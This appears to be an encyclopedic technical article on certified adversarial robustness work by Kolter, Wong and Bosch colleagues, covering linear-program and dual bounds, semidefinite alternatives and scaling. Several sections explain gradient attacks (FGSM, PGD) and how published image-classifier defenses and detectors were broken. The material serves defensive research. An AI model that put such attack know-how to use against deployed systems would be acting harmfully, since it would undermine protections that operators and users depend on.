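# Certified and provable adversarial robustness research at Carnegie Mellon, 2017–2021

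## Adversarial examples, threat models and what a certificate proves

Adversarial robustness is the area of machine learning that deals with inputs someone may have altered on purpose. In the standard case, image classification, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Some defenses have survived every attack tried on them, and others come with a mathematical proof of robustness. Between 2017 and 2021, a group around Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on both kinds with researchers from the German engineering company Bosch.

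### Small changes and how to measure them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The researchers used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would move an image into a class of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise does much less damage. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them barely readable to people, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, even though those had been changed far less.

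In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that needs only a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. This shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the total shifts by about 96m, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random changes would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them.

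Testing or proving robustness to small changes requires a definition of "small". A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. Most research uses a norm ball, which contains all changes whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most a fixed radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 ball lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many, as long as its total length is at most ε.

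Digital images usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore allows every value in the image to rise or fall by up to eight steps. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.0 could move one pixel across its entire range, or a thousand pixels by eight steps each. Neither norm matches human eyesight very well, but researchers use them because they are simple to compute with and because images that are close together under either one look alike.

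A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Researchers usually assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's weights and a full description of the defense.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Attackers typically use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and its gradient shows which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every value by the full ε in a single step, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each one, which for an ℓ∞ ball means clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Attackers often run PGD several times from random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the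 network.

Adversarial training runs such an attack during training, so that the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left that error at 86% or more.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula, which most later work shares:

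$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, each x is a training image with correct label y, L is the loss, and Δ is the threat model. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible.

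For a deep network, the inner problem has many local peaks, and PGD may not reach the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The networks they trained against PGD were robust for the time, with 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. But they conceded that there could be isolated higher peaks that gradient steps would not reach.

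### Why defenses kept breaking

Many other defenses appeared in these years, and most failed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time. Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed how to get past all ten detection methods it examined.

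*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) did the most to discredit testing as a basis for trust. It examined nine papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what it called obfuscated gradients. These defenses made the gradient useless, so PGD could not find the adversarial examples that still existed.

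Thermometer encoding is one of several ways a defense can deprive an attacker of a usable gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), which changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward as normal but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Under this attack, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%. The defense had included adversarial training, which did better on its own, at about 50%.

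Another defense resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient differed from run to run. Its designers had called an attack over a larger number of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step and cut the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third system, PixelDefend, passed the image through a chain of computations so long that the gradient vanished. Its accuracy dropped from 46% to 9% once the attackers replaced the chain with a simple approximation.

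The attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The defenses in the two papers that held up both used adversarial training. Some of the original tests had already shown signs of weakness. In those of thermometer encoding, adversarial examples generated on a different network did more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can use those examples too and should therefore do at least as much damage, so the result showed that the white-box attack was poor.

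Better testing would have caught some of this, but it could not have removed the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out: one successful attack refutes a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, called the situation "untenable" for systems where being fooled once may have serious consequences. They concluded that a classifier should come with a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows everything about it. Later work supported their pessimism about testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more published defenses, even though the designers had already tested their own work with attacks tailored to it. Adversarial training is the main exception. *Laundering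 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, still counts it among the few defenses that withstand such attacks, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Certificates, exact and conservative

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within the threat model alters the model's prediction. Empirical robustness is accuracy against the attacks tried so far. A proof needs an upper bound on the inner maximum of the training objective, which is the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. An attack gives only a lower bound, because it produces one particular harmful change and a stronger attack may raise the loss further.

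Wong and Kolter use certificates to compute a robust error bound, the share of test inputs that lack a certificate of correct classification. No attack within the threat model can raise the error on the test set above this bound. Other papers report the complement, certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius.

The most direct way to obtain a certificate is to verify the network exactly. These networks consist of linear steps and ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each ReLU is in one of two states, and once all the states are fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyze. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete,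 so no known method is fast in every case.

Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The conditions describe the network and an allowed change to the input that alters its output. If they have no solution, the network is robust at that input. Reluplex lets ReLUs temporarily take inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two states only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

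Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU a variable that must equal 0 or 1 and passed the problem to an optimization solver. Most ReLUs never change state within a small norm ball and need no such variable. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 per image remained undecided, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds. For a network of the same shape trained with PGD instead, the figures were 546 ReLUs and 136 seconds. The time exact verification takes therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained. The largest network they handled had 107,496 ReLUs and misclassified 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

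Sound but incomplete methods give up exactness for speed. Every input they certify is robust, but they may fail to certify other inputs that are also robust. Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation, for example, replaces the exact set of outputs a network can reach with a larger convex set. If no output in the larger set changes the prediction, the input is certified. If some output does, the input may still be robust, because perhaps no actual image produces that output. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analyzed, certifies the majority vote of a classifier over many noisy copies of the input, with a small, adjustable chance of error.

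Tjeng and colleagues later computed the exact adversarial error of one of Wong and Kolter's networks. At ℓ∞ radius 0.1 on the 10,000 MNIST test images, the true error was 4.38%, compared with 4.11% found by PGD and Wong and Kolter's upper bound of 5.82%. The attack had missed 27 vulnerable images, and the relaxation had failed to certify 144 safe ones. Both gaps grow with the radius. For a network of the same shape at radius 0.4, the true error was 49% and the bound was 62%, but PGD found only 39%, so relying on PGD alone would have overestimated that network's robustness by ten percentage points.

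### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same throughout the norm ball, but the prediction can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "seven" would be certified at any radius. The robust error bound and certified accuracy therefore count a certified prediction as a success only if it is also correct. On a new image whose true label is unknown, a certificate can show only that no allowed change would flip the prediction.

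A certificate does not cover anything outside its threat model. A proof for radius 8/255 does not guarantee robustness at 9/255. Wong and Kolter cite work in which specially made eyeglasses defeated face recognition, and other work in which simple rotations and shifts of the image fooled a classifier. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by a large amount, which puts the rotated image far outside a small ℓ∞ ball around the original.

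A certificate applies only to the input it was computed for. A robust error bound of 5.82% is proven for one set of test images but is only a statistical estimate for similar images. A user can repeat the computation on each new input and flag those that fail as possibly adversarial. Wong and Kolter showed that this catches every adversarial example within the norm ball, though it also flags some non-adversarial images.

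### The people and the papers

Kolter held posts at both Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Bosch helped pay for the research. Eric Wong, then a doctoral student in the university's machine learning department, co-wrote most of the papers. Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld wrote the main paper on randomized smoothing with Kolter, Leslie Rice worked on fast adversarial training, and Pratyush Maini worked on defending against several norms at once. Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of Bosch also took part. Wong and Kolter had already thanked Schmidt for comments on their first paper. Metzen knew the history of broken defenses firsthand, having co-written a 2017 paper on detecting adversarial examples.

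These are the main papers, by the year in which each first appeared online:

- 2017: Wong and Kolter, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*
- 2018: Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses*
- 2019: Cohen and colleagues, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*
- 2019: Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*
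- 2019: Li, Schmidt and Kolter, *Adversarial Camera Stickers*
- 2019: Maini, Wong and Kolter, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*
- 2020: Wong, Rice and Kolter, *Fast Is Better Than Free*
- 2020: Rosenfeld, Winston, Ravikumar and Kolter, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*
- 2020: Rice, Wong and Kolter, *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*
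- 2020: Salman, Sun, Yang, Kapoor and Kolter, *Denoised Smoothing*
- 2020: Wong and Kolter, *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*

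## Bounding a ReLU network with a linear program and its dual

The first of these papers, which Wong and Kolter posted in November 2017, showed how to certify a network without verifying it exactly, and how to train the network so that most inputs can be certified. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for another class. If the margin stays positive throughout the norm ball, no allowed change to the input can make the network score the other class higher. Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball. If that bound is positive for every other class, the input is certified.

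### The outputs an attacker can reach

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show every step. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, a, and applies a ReLU to it to get its output, h.

$$a_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad a_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad h_j=\max(a_j,0),\qquad \text{margin}=3.5-h_1-h_2$$

The input is (0, 0), where the margin is 3.5, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε = 1. The attacker tries to maximize h₁ + h₂. If both units are on, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one unit is on, its output is also at most 2. The true worst margin is therefore 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the network is robust at this input.

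The pairs (h₁, h₂) the attacker can produce fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The adversarial polytope is Wong and Kolter's name for the set of all outputs that a network can reach from the norm ball. In a real network this set is usually not convex, which makes it hard to search for the worst point. They enclose it in a larger convex set, the convex outer polytope of the paper's title, and search that instead.

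Interval arithmetic gives the crudest enclosure. Each weighted sum lies between −2 and 2, so each hidden output lies between 0 and 2, and the enclosure is the whole square with corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2). At (2, 2) the margin would be −0.5, so interval arithmetic fails to certify the input. But no input reaches that corner, because the attacker needs x₂ = 1 to get h₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1 to get h₂ = 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and does not account for their shared input.

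### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

Wong and Kolter keep the connection between the units and relax only the ReLUs, which are nonlinear because their graph has a kink at zero. The other parts of the problem (the limits on the input, the weighted sums and the margin) are already linear.

Suppose that a ReLU's input a must lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. There are three cases. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on, and h = a exactly. If u is zero or less, the unit is always off, and h = 0 exactly. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is undecided, and the relaxation lets the pair (a, h) lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

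$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(a-l)$$

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Replacing the kinks with the triangle's inequalities turns the search for the lowest margin into a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Solvers can do this reliably even with many variables. The program allows all the values the real network can produce and some it cannot, so its minimum is never higher than the true worst margin.

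In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, and the third inequality becomes h ≤ ½a + 1. Adding the two units' inequalities gives

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)+2\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3$$

In the linear program, h₁ + h₂ can reach at most 3, so the lowest margin is 0.5 and the input is safe. For example, at x = (1, 0) both weighted sums equal 1, and the triangle allows each hidden output to rise to 1.5, although a real ReLU would give 1. The relaxation cuts the corner off the square of pairs (h₁, h₂) along the line h₁ + h₂ = 3. This removes every point in the square where the sum is above 3.5, as an attack requires.

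Kolter's research group, Locus Lab (2019), tried the linear program on a slightly larger problem in a tutorial. The group trained a network with 100 hidden units to separate twelve points in the plane, without any defense, and then solved one program per point. The program certified eight points. For three others, the norm ball crossed the decision boundary, so no certificate was possible. The last point was visibly safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. On ordinary networks trained on real data, the relaxation is usually too loose, and the program certifies almost nothing.

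The linear program is also slow to solve. Each image needs a separate program for every wrong class, with variables for every unit in the network, and training would require solving them all again after each change to the weights.

### A bound from one backward pass

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose variables act as multipliers on the constraints of the first. When the first program is a minimization, any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a number no higher than the first program's minimum. This property, weak duality, is what makes the method fast. There is no need to find the best dual values, because any permitted choice gives a valid bound:

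$$\text{dual value}\;\le\;\text{minimum of the linear program}\;\le\;\text{true worst margin}$$

The calculation in the example already worked this way. Multiplying each unit's upper inequality by 1 and adding the results gave an expression in x₁ alone, whose largest value is obvious without searching over h₁ and h₂. The dual applies the same method to a network of any depth.

Wong and Kolter found that the dual's constraints have the form of another neural network, which runs from output to input and is almost identical to backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts with a number at the output and multiplies it by each layer's weights in reverse order. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same for units that are always on or always off, but at an undecided unit it multiplies by u/(u−l), the slope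 of the triangle's upper edge.

Let ν₃, ν₂ and ν₁ be the values at the output, the hidden layer and the input, W₁ and W₂ the two layers' weights, and b₁ and b₂ the constants that the layers add. The bound for a network with one hidden layer is then

$$J=-\nu_3^{\top}b_2-\nu_2^{\top}b_1-\nu_1^{\top}x-\varepsilon\lVert\nu_1\rVert_1+\sum_{j\ \text{undecided}} l_j\,\max(\nu_{2,j},0)$$

The first three terms account for the constants and the unaltered input. The fourth, ε times the sum of the absolute values in ν₁, is the most the attacker can gain by moving the input. The last term comes from the relaxation. Each l in it is negative, so each undecided unit can only lower the bound.

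For the example, treat the margin as the network's single output, with weights (−1, −1) and constant 3.5.

1. The backward pass starts with ν₃ = −1.
2. Multiplying by the output weights gives (1, 1) at the hidden layer.
3. Both units are undecided with slope 2/(2 + 2) = ½, so ν₂ = (½, ½).
4. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives ν₁ = (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0).
5. The constant contributes 3.5, the attacker's movement −1 × (1 + 0) = −1, and the two undecided units −2 × ½ = −1 each. The other terms are zero.

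The result is 3.5 − 1 − 2 = 0.5, which equals the minimum of the linear program. The zero in ν₁ arises because moving x₂ raises one weighted sum exactly as much as it lowers the other, which interval arithmetic does not account for.

The dual value does not always match the linear program's. In the example, the attacker wants both hidden outputs high, and the triangle has only one upper edge. When the attacker wants an output low, two edges limit it, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, and so does any line h ≥ αa with α between 0 and 1. The only free choice left in the dual is α. If the margin were 3.5 − h₁ + h₂, setting α = 1 for the second unit would give a valid but much weaker bound of 0.5, while α = ½ would give 1.5, the true worst margin.

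Finding the best α for every unit would amount to solving the linear program. Wong and Kolter instead set α to u/(u−l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. This loosens the bound somewhat but allows it to be computed in a single pass. Other groups soon derived much the same calculation by propagating bounds forward through the network. Locus Lab describes two of the resulting methods, Fast-Lin and CROWN, as virtually identical to its own.

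### Finding l and u layer by layer

The triangles require bounds on every ReLU's input before the calculation starts. For the first hidden layer, these bounds are exact and easy to compute because each weighted sum behaves like a linear classifier. In the example, they are 0 ± 1 × (1 + 1), or −2 and 2.

Wong and Kolter use the same method to bound the inputs to units in deeper layers. Finding the lowest possible input to a third-layer unit, for example, has the same structure as finding the lowest margin, except that the network stops at that unit and the unit's weighted sum replaces the margin. A backward pass from the unit gives the lower bound l, and a pass with the opposite sign gives the upper bound u. These passes need bounds only for the earlier layers, so the algorithm computes bounds one layer at a time, from the first layer to the output.

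Slack in an early layer widens the triangles in all the later ones. Suppose that 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ were the input to a ReLU in a second hidden layer instead of the final margin. Interval arithmetic puts it between −0.5 and 3.5, so the unit is undecided and needs a triangle. The backward pass gives a lower bound of 0.5, so the unit is always on and the relaxation treats it exactly. But with α fixed at ½, the backward pass gives an upper bound of 4.5, which is looser than the 3.5 from interval arithmetic.

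These extra passes take up most of the computation. By storing intermediate results, the algorithm can compute the bounds in one sweep through the network, but it must carry a separate set of numbers for each hidden unit. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of units, a problem the group addressed the following year with random projections.

### Training on the bound

Nothing in the calculation goes beyond what deep learning software already does to compute gradients. The bound can therefore serve as a training loss. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins m between the correct class y and each other class k:

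$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{-m_k}\Big)$$

A lower margin always means a higher loss, so when Wong and Kolter replace every margin with its lower bound from the dual network, the resulting loss is at least as high as any allowed attack could cause. It may be higher because the relaxation is loose and because the bound uses a separate worst case for each margin, while a real attacker has to choose a single change to the image.

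If the example network had only two classes, its loss at the unaltered input would be 0.03 and its true worst-case loss 0.20. Training on the dual bound would use a loss of 0.47, and training on interval arithmetic would use 0.97. Both bounds overestimate the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training may underestimate it. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) argue that minimizing an underestimate draws the optimizer toward networks on which the attack happens to fail, while minimizing an overestimate steers it away from networks on which the bound is loose.

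A relaxation that certifies almost nothing on an ordinary network can still be useful, because training can raise the bound. It can do this by making the network more robust or by making it easier to analyze, for example by leaving fewer ReLUs undecided. When Locus Lab trained a new network on the dual bound for the twelve points in the plane, all twelve received certificates, even though the dual bound is looser than the linear program that had certified only eight.

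### Results on digits and clothing

For MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a network with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 4,804 ReLUs. They allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1, about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which has small grayscale pictures of clothing instead of digits.

| Data set | Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Robust error bound |
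|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | On the dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | On the dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy on the digits by less than one percentage point, and the gap between the PGD error and the bound was less than two points.

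For clothing, the gap is still small, at about three points, but the error on unaltered images more than doubled. The certificate is informative, but about a classifier that few people would want to use. A change of 0.1 can wipe out the faint differences between a shirt and a coat, while it leaves most of the strokes intact in digits, which are nearly black and white.

Training the MNIST network, which was small even by 2017 standards, took about five hours on one GPU. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

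### Detecting adversarial examples at test time

On a new image, whose correct label is unknown, the backward pass starts from the class the network predicts, and Wong and Kolter's detector flags the image if it gets no certificate. The detector flags every adversarial example within the radius because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes an image x, which the network labels "three", by at most ε into x′, which the network labels "eight". The ball of radius ε around x′ then contains x, so the network's prediction is not constant throughout that ball, and a sound method cannot certify x′. This holds regardless of how the attacker found x′ or whether the attacker knew about the detector, which distinguishes it from the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier in 2017.

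The detector would also flag some unaltered images, either because they lie close to a decision boundary or because the relaxation is too loose to certify them. On MNIST, 5.82% of test images have no certificate of correct classification. These include the 1.80% that the network misclassifies, some of which may be certified for the wrong label and so would not be flagged. The detector would therefore flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered digits. For Fashion-MNIST the same calculation gives between 12.80% and 34.53%, and a system that sends at least one unaltered image in eight to a human is much harder to use.

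### The semidefinite alternative

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, at Stanford, independently developed a certificate for the same threat model at almost the same time. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and starts from the fact that, within the norm ball, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient in the ball.

In the worked example, the gradient of h₁ + h₂ is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), where each s is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. Raghunathan and colleagues let each s take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. Here the absolute values of the gradient's entries still add up to at most 2, which gives a worst margin of 1.5, the exact value. For a large network, however, maximizing this sum resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard,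 but it can be relaxed by replacing each unknown number with a vector and each product of two numbers with the dot product of their vectors. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle.

In the example, this relaxation raises the maximum from 2 to 1 + √2 (about 2.41). The certified margin is therefore about 1.09, which is below the true 1.5 but above the linear program's 0.5. The bound is tighter because the vectors constrain h₁ and h₂ jointly, whereas the triangles let each exceed its true value independently.

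At (5, 0), the order is reversed and the linear program gives the tighter bound. Both units stay on throughout the ball, so the linear program has no undecided units and gives the exact maximum rise in h₁ + h₂, which is 2. The semidefinite bound still allows a rise of 2.41 because it depends only on the weights, not on the input. This is useful in practice because one semidefinite program for each pair of classes works for every image. Solving these programs took about eight hours for a whole model.

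Raghunathan and colleagues also used duality to train networks on their bound. Their MNIST network, with 500 hidden units, had an error of 4.2% on unaltered images and a certified limit of 35% at ε = 0.1. Most of the difference between that limit and Wong and Kolter's 5.82% comes from the network, because Wong and Kolter's method gave a limit of 26% when used to train a network of the same shape. Raghunathan's network did better under PGD, with 15% error compared with 22% for Wong and Kolter's network of that shape.

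Each training method produced a network suited to its own bound, and each group's bound was nearly useless on the other group's network. The linear bound guaranteed only that the semidefinite network's error was at most 99%, and the semidefinite bound guaranteed at most 93% for Wong and Kolter's network. PGD attacks produced far lower error on both. The ReLUs are part of the explanation. For a typical input, about 20% of the hidden units in Wong and Kolter's network were not fixed as on or off, compared with 75% in the semidefinite network.

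*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a second semidefinite program that came closer to a general-purpose certificate. It described each ReLU by three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0. The last condition forces h to equal either a or zero. These conditions can be chained through any number of layers. On 1,000 test digits, the new program bounded the error of both one-hidden-layer networks at 20%, lower than each network's own bound.

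It also gave a limit of 18% for a four-layer network trained only with PGD adversarial training. PGD could fool that network on 9% of the digits, and the linear program certified nothing on it. The comparison puts Wong and Kolter's approach at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Raghunathan and colleagues supplied both programs with layer bounds from interval arithmetic rather than from backward passes. The new program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program, and Locus Lab notes that it cannot be used for training. Wong and Kolter's bound was looser, but it already worked for deep convolutional networks and was fast enough to compute at every training step.

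## Training larger certified networks with random projections and cascades

Wong and Kolter's bound worked only for small networks of the simplest shape. In *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (May 2018), Wong, Schmidt and colleagues rebuilt the bound from interchangeable parts so that it covered modern architectures. The computation for the original bound grew with the square of the number of units, so they estimated the bound with random projections during training. The training loss also left much of a large network's capacity unused, so they combined several networks into a cascade. The cascades produced the paper's best results, but other researchers at Carnegie Mellon proved in 2022 that a cascade's certificates are not valid.

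### Building the dual network from parts

The 2017 derivation assumed a plain stack of layers, each of which passes its output only to the next. Residual networks, or ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry one layer's output past several others and add it to the output of a later layer. To avoid a new derivation for every architecture, Wong and colleagues worked out a separate dual for each type of layer, using a tool from convex analysis called the Fenchel conjugate:

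$$f^*(y)=\max_x\;\big(xy-f(x)\big)$$

For a function of one variable, the conjugate f*(y) is the largest amount by which the line of slope y through the origin exceeds f. Lowering the line by that amount gives yx − f*(y), which never rises above f, so the conjugate lets us replace a complicated function with straight lines beneath it.

The triangle's upper edge from the earlier example is one of these lines. The ReLU's input a lay between −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted its output h to be high, so −h is the function to bound from below. Its conjugate at slope −½ is 1, which gives −h ≥ −½a − 1, or h ≤ ½a + 1, as before.

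A dual layer consists of a rule for passing the values ν backward and an amount to subtract from the bound. The bound is valid if this amount is the exact conjugate or anything larger, but a larger amount makes the bound looser.

| Layer | Backward rule | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Wz + b | Multiply by the transpose of W | νᵀb (exact) |
| ReLU | Multiply by 0 if always off, 1 if always on, u/(u−l) if undecided | −l·max(ν, 0) for each undecided unit |
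| Skip connection | Add the value from the later layer | Nothing |

The rest of the calculation is the same as in 2017, except that an ℓ2 ball requires the ℓ2 norm of ν₁ instead of the ℓ1 norm.

Skip connections also appear in the dual network, but they run in the opposite direction. Suppose the two-unit example had a skip connection that added x₁ to the margin, making it 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ + x₁. The path through the ReLUs sends (1, 0) back to the input as before, and the skip connection sends (−1, 0). These cancel, so ν₁ = (0, 0) and the bound is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. The true worst margin is 2.5. Bounding the two paths separately would give 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and no certificate, because it would let the attacker choose a different x₁ for each path.

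An algorithm called AutoDual assembles these parts for any network, much as deep learning software assembles gradients from a rule for each operation. It still finds every l and u in a single sweep, as long as all the backward rules are linear. Wong and colleagues also worked out dual layers for other components, including batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. At test time the mean and spread are constants, so batch normalization is a linear layer. It may speed up training, but they found that it weakens the bound, because it centers the inputs to the ReLUs near zero, where the relaxation is loosest.

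### Estimating an ℓ1 norm with Cauchy random numbers

Most of the computation goes into finding the ℓ1 norm of ν₁ for each hidden unit. For a whole layer, ν₁ is a table with one row per pixel and one column per unit, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values in each column. The exact method sends one vector through the dual network for every pixel, and more for the undecided units in each layer. It can't add up the rows first and send a single vector, as it could for a plain sum, because positive and negative entries would cancel.

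Wong and colleagues replaced this calculation with an estimate based on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A Cauchy variable with scale d has an absolute value below d exactly half the time. Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁*, explain the property that makes it useful. If R₁ to Rₙ are independent Cauchy variables with scale 1, then

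$$v_1R_1+\dots+v_nR_n\quad\text{is a Cauchy variable with scale}\quad |v_1|+\dots+|v_n|$$

For v = (3, −4), the sum 3R₁ − 4R₂ has scale 7, which is the ℓ1 norm of v. The median absolute value of this sum over several random draws of R₁ and R₂ estimates the norm. The average absolute value would not work, because the tails are so heavy that its expected value is infinite.

Once l and u are known, the dual network is linear, so the algorithm can apply the random projection at the start. For a CIFAR-10 image, it passes 50 random vectors through the network instead of one vector for each of the 3,072 input values. The same method works for the term for undecided units, because max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2. The median estimates the sum of the absolute values, and one additional vector gives the rest. For a fixed number of random vectors, the amount of computation now grows linearly with the number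 of hidden units.

In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of GPU memory at about 50,000 hidden units. The estimate still worked at 4.2 million and took just under a second for ten images.

By Li and colleagues' formula, the estimate's typical error with 50 projections is about 22% of the true norm. With 20 or fewer, the median is also biased upward, which makes the bound too pessimistic on average. Even so, Wong and colleagues reported that training with 10 projections gave about the same test error on MNIST as training with the exact bound, and took less than a minute per epoch (one pass through the training images) and under 700 megabytes of memory. The noise also narrowed the gap between performance on training and test images.

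The median can fall below the true norm and make the bound too optimistic, so the estimated bound is used for training but cannot serve as a certificate. At test time the exact bound can be computed, because the computer no longer has to store intermediate values for the gradients.

For networks too large even for that, Wong and colleagues derived a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It uses a geometric mean instead of the median and inflates the result to allow for error. To be 99% confident that all 6,572 estimates hold for their small MNIST network, they would repeat each 200-projection estimate ten times, take the largest result and raise it by 28%. That takes 2,000 random vectors for an image with only 784 pixels, so the method makes sense only for far larger problems.

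### What single networks achieved

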